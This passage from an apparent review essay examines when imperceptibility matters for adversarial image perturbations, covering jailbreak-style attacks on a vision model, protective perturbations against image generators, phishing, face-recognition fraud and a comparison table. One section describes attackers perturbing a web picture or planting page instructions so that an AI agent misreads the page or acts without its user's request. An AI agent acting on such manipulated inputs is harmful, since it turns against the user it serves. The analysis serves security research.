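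Fainter perturbations can let an attacker continue for longer, but they fool the model less often. Suppose that a reviewer checks every picture and ends the attack at the first flag. At a budget of 16 levels, M-Attack-V2 succeeded against GPT-6 Astra on 68 percent of pictures, and viewers flagged 42 percent. At 8 levels, it succeeded on 44 percent, and viewers flagged 27.4 percent. Both budgets give about 1.6 successes for each flagged picture, so the fainter perturbation would last longer but achieve no more in total. At 4 levels the success rate was 13 percent, so the attacker would get more successes per flag only if viewers flagged fewer than 8 percent of the pictures. The answer would be different if discovery led to prison and not just to a blocked account, because a flag would then harm the attacker far more than the lost opportunity does.

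Another defence of the standard benchmark is that Goodfellow and his co-authors intended small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to score, not as a model of real attacks. They hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the paper, suggests that the problem stayed popular partly because one short equation defines it and researchers can work on it without knowing about a particular application. Goodfellow still considers it useful basic research that may help security later. This is a reasonable case for studying small perturbations, but it isn't evidence that attackers use them.

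The criticism has remained relevant. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to vision systems in use. In 2024, Fenaux and Kerschbaum wrote that the criticism still partly held, although researchers had moved towards unrestricted attacks and attackers with less knowledge of the model. Imperceptibility is easier to justify in two newer uses of perturbations than in most of the examples from 2018.

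### Protecting photographs and art

People who publish photographs or art may want to stop others from training an image generator to imitate them. Three to five pictures are often enough to teach a generator a new face or object, though a good likeness of a face can take about 20. Before publishing a picture, the owner can add a perturbation that disrupts this training.

Xu and colleagues compute such a perturbation by alternating between training part of Stable Diffusion on the picture and changing the pixel values in the direction that increases the generator's error. The second step is projected gradient descent, with an image generator in place of a classifier. Someone who later trains a generator on the protected pictures should get distorted faces or the wrong person.

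Here the starting image is fixed, because the owner wants to publish this particular picture. The owner will look at the result, has the original for comparison, and will not publish a picture with visible damage. Withholding the picture would be easier, but it would defeat the purpose. This case matches the four conditions most closely, even though the person who adds the perturbation is trying to protect something. The public never see the original and could tolerate a somewhat larger change, so the owner's standards set the limit. A painter may be stricter about a clear sky than someone posting holiday photographs.

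Early protection methods fell far short of such standards. One used a budget of 32 levels and another about 25, both above the brightness formula's threshold for every background. Xu and colleagues used 4 levels in their main experiments. In their user study, volunteers picked out the protected picture 88.3 percent of the time at 16 levels, but it is unclear whether they could see the changes at 4.

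Perturbations of 4 levels gave only partial protection. With one common training method, a score for how closely the generated faces matched the real person fell from 0.69 to 0.51. Face-detection software failed to find a face in 10 percent of the generated pictures, up from 0.5 percent without protection. At 16 levels, the generated pictures were almost unrecognisable, but so many volunteers could see the perturbation that few owners would accept it.

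Making the protection effective is even harder for the owner. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whoever moves second has a large advantage, and the owner has to move first. An imitator can try filters or a different generator on the published picture, but the owner cannot strengthen the protection on copies other people already have. A visible pattern could also help a skilled imitator work out how to remove the protection, so the owner has a second reason to keep the perturbation faint.

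Xu and colleagues tested two methods of removing the protective perturbation, noisy upscaling and Impress. Noisy upscaling comes from a 2025 paper in which Hönig and colleagues argue that perturbations cannot reliably protect artists. A similarity score between generated and real pictures was 83.1 without protection and 71.9 with it. Upscaling brought the score back to 77.6, and Impress brought it to 74.6. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the generator still failed to reproduce the faces faithfully and that upscaling badly damaged the pictures. But upscaling restored about half of the lost similarity, and imitators can keep trying new methods for as long as the picture is available.

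### Pictures that an agent reads while a person watches

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and agents built on them can also take actions, such as clicking buttons on a web page. The user may be watching the same screen. An attacker who controls one picture on the page, such as an advertisement, might perturb it so that the agent misreads the page or does something the user did not ask for.

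The attacker can choose the picture, and the user has no original to compare it with, so the picture only has to look ordinary. This puts the attack in the non-suspicious row of the table. If the agent works unattended, the picture does not even have to look ordinary. How much an attacker gains from hiding a perturbation therefore depends on how closely people supervise their agents.

A user who is watching may also notice what the agent does. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a similar case in which an attacker hides a command to a voice assistant in a recording that sounds harmless. If the assistant confirms the command aloud, the listener will learn of it however well the recording hides it. Similarly, an agent that asks before it spends money gives the user a chance to stop the attack, even if they saw nothing wrong in the picture.

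It may be easier to attack the agent by writing instructions for it somewhere on the page. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify this as indirect prompt injection in the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. A faint perturbation would mainly be useful when the agent resists written instructions and its user would notice a strange picture.

It is also uncertain how well these attacks work. Most of the perturbations Lan and colleagues tested failed to transfer to other decision models. Steering an agent through several steps would be harder than causing one wrong choice, because the agent sees a new screen at each step. Vassilev and colleagues describe the evidence on models that combine text and pictures as mixed. Some papers found that the combination gives some protection, while others found that attackers could manipulate the text and the picture together.

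### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to compare web pages with those of well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about about 9,000 phishing pages, according to their slides. (Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600 for what appears to be the same study.) Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In about 100 cases, attackers had apparently altered the images to avoid detection, but with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

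This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use gradients, because the company sends a page to its analysts only when the detector's confidence is in a middle range. The analysts would not have seen an attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless. Incident databases also miss attacks that nobody notices. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be using gradients even though nobody can prove it yet, and call for research on how to recognise such attacks afterwards.

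The evidence had not changed much by May 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that any intruder has used gradients to escape detection.

The viewer's reaction also matters in phishing, because the viewer is the intended victim. The page has to stop the software from recognising the brand it imitates while still convincing the person, who will leave if something seems wrong. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots that included phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. Participants were not told that the study was about phishing. Some phishing pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants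 easily recognised other pages as fake.

Victims compare a phishing page with their memory of the real one, so the attacker can alter it considerably. Hao, Diwan and colleagues designed the LogoMorph attack around the observation that users can overlook large changes to a logo if it keeps its meaning. A phishing page therefore has to be inconspicuous, but it need not be indistinguishable from the real page.

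Attacks on face recognition have been similarly crude. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a man in New Jersey had used wigs to verify fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attackers needed the system to accept a false identity, and a person looking at their pictures might have caught some of them.

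Catalogues of "real-world" attacks need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. The problems it identifies include attacks that would not achieve a real attacker's goals and attacks that academics carried out without malice, which leave it unclear who would want to do the same. Vassilev and colleagues likewise describe several successful attacks on commercial malware and e-mail filters as research demonstrations that did not lead to attacks by criminals.

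An attacker also has to defeat the whole system, not just the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers. The upper layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system responds after a delay, so spammers may not find out which part stopped them. A perturbation that reliably fools an image classifier in a laboratory could fail against a system like this for reasons unrelated to the image.

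### Comparing contexts

Imperceptibility also has only a small role in the NIST taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that predict or classify, they list three goals: making the system unavailable (availability), making it give wrong outputs (integrity) and extracting private information (privacy). For systems that generate text or pictures, they add misuse, which means getting around restrictions on what the system may produce.

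An adversarial image is an evasion attack, which violates a model's integrity after training. The attacker has to control the input, and a black-box attacker may also need to query the model, typically fewer than 1,000 times with recent methods. A protective perturbation fits better under poisoning, because it does its damage during training. Vassilev and colleagues treat imperceptibility as a common property of evasion attacks, or a limit that attackers often accept, not as a goal.

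The table below applies the four conditions to the main examples and, for comparison, to the standard benchmark. The weights are judgments. "High" means the attempt usually fails if the aim is not met, "medium" means the aim helps or a weaker version is enough, and "low" means it makes little difference. Imperceptibility here includes being inconspicuous, and effectiveness means working outside the attacker's own computer.

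| Context | Who looks at the image | Do they have the original? | Error wanted | Misclassification | Imperceptibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | Usually nobody | Not applicable | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | High | High, by the rules | Low |
| Pirated broadcast | An audience that wants the stream | No, and they do not mind changes | The software fails to match the video | High | Low | High |
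| Phishing page | The intended victim | No, only a memory of the brand's page | The detector takes the page for a harmless one | High | Medium | High |
| Banned visitor, with guards | Guards who do not know the face | No | Any identity not on the banned list | High | Medium | High |
| Stolen phone | Only the thief | Not applicable | The phone accepts the face as its owner's | High | Low | High |
| Stop sign | Drivers and passers-by | No, but they know what the sign looks like | The car fails to stop | Low, since removing the sign also works | Low to medium | High |
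| Protected photograph or artwork | The owner, then the public | The owner does, the public does not | A generator fails to imitate the person or style | High | High | High |
| Picture read by an agent | The user, if anyone | No | A particular wrong answer or action | High | Medium if the user is watching, otherwise low | High |
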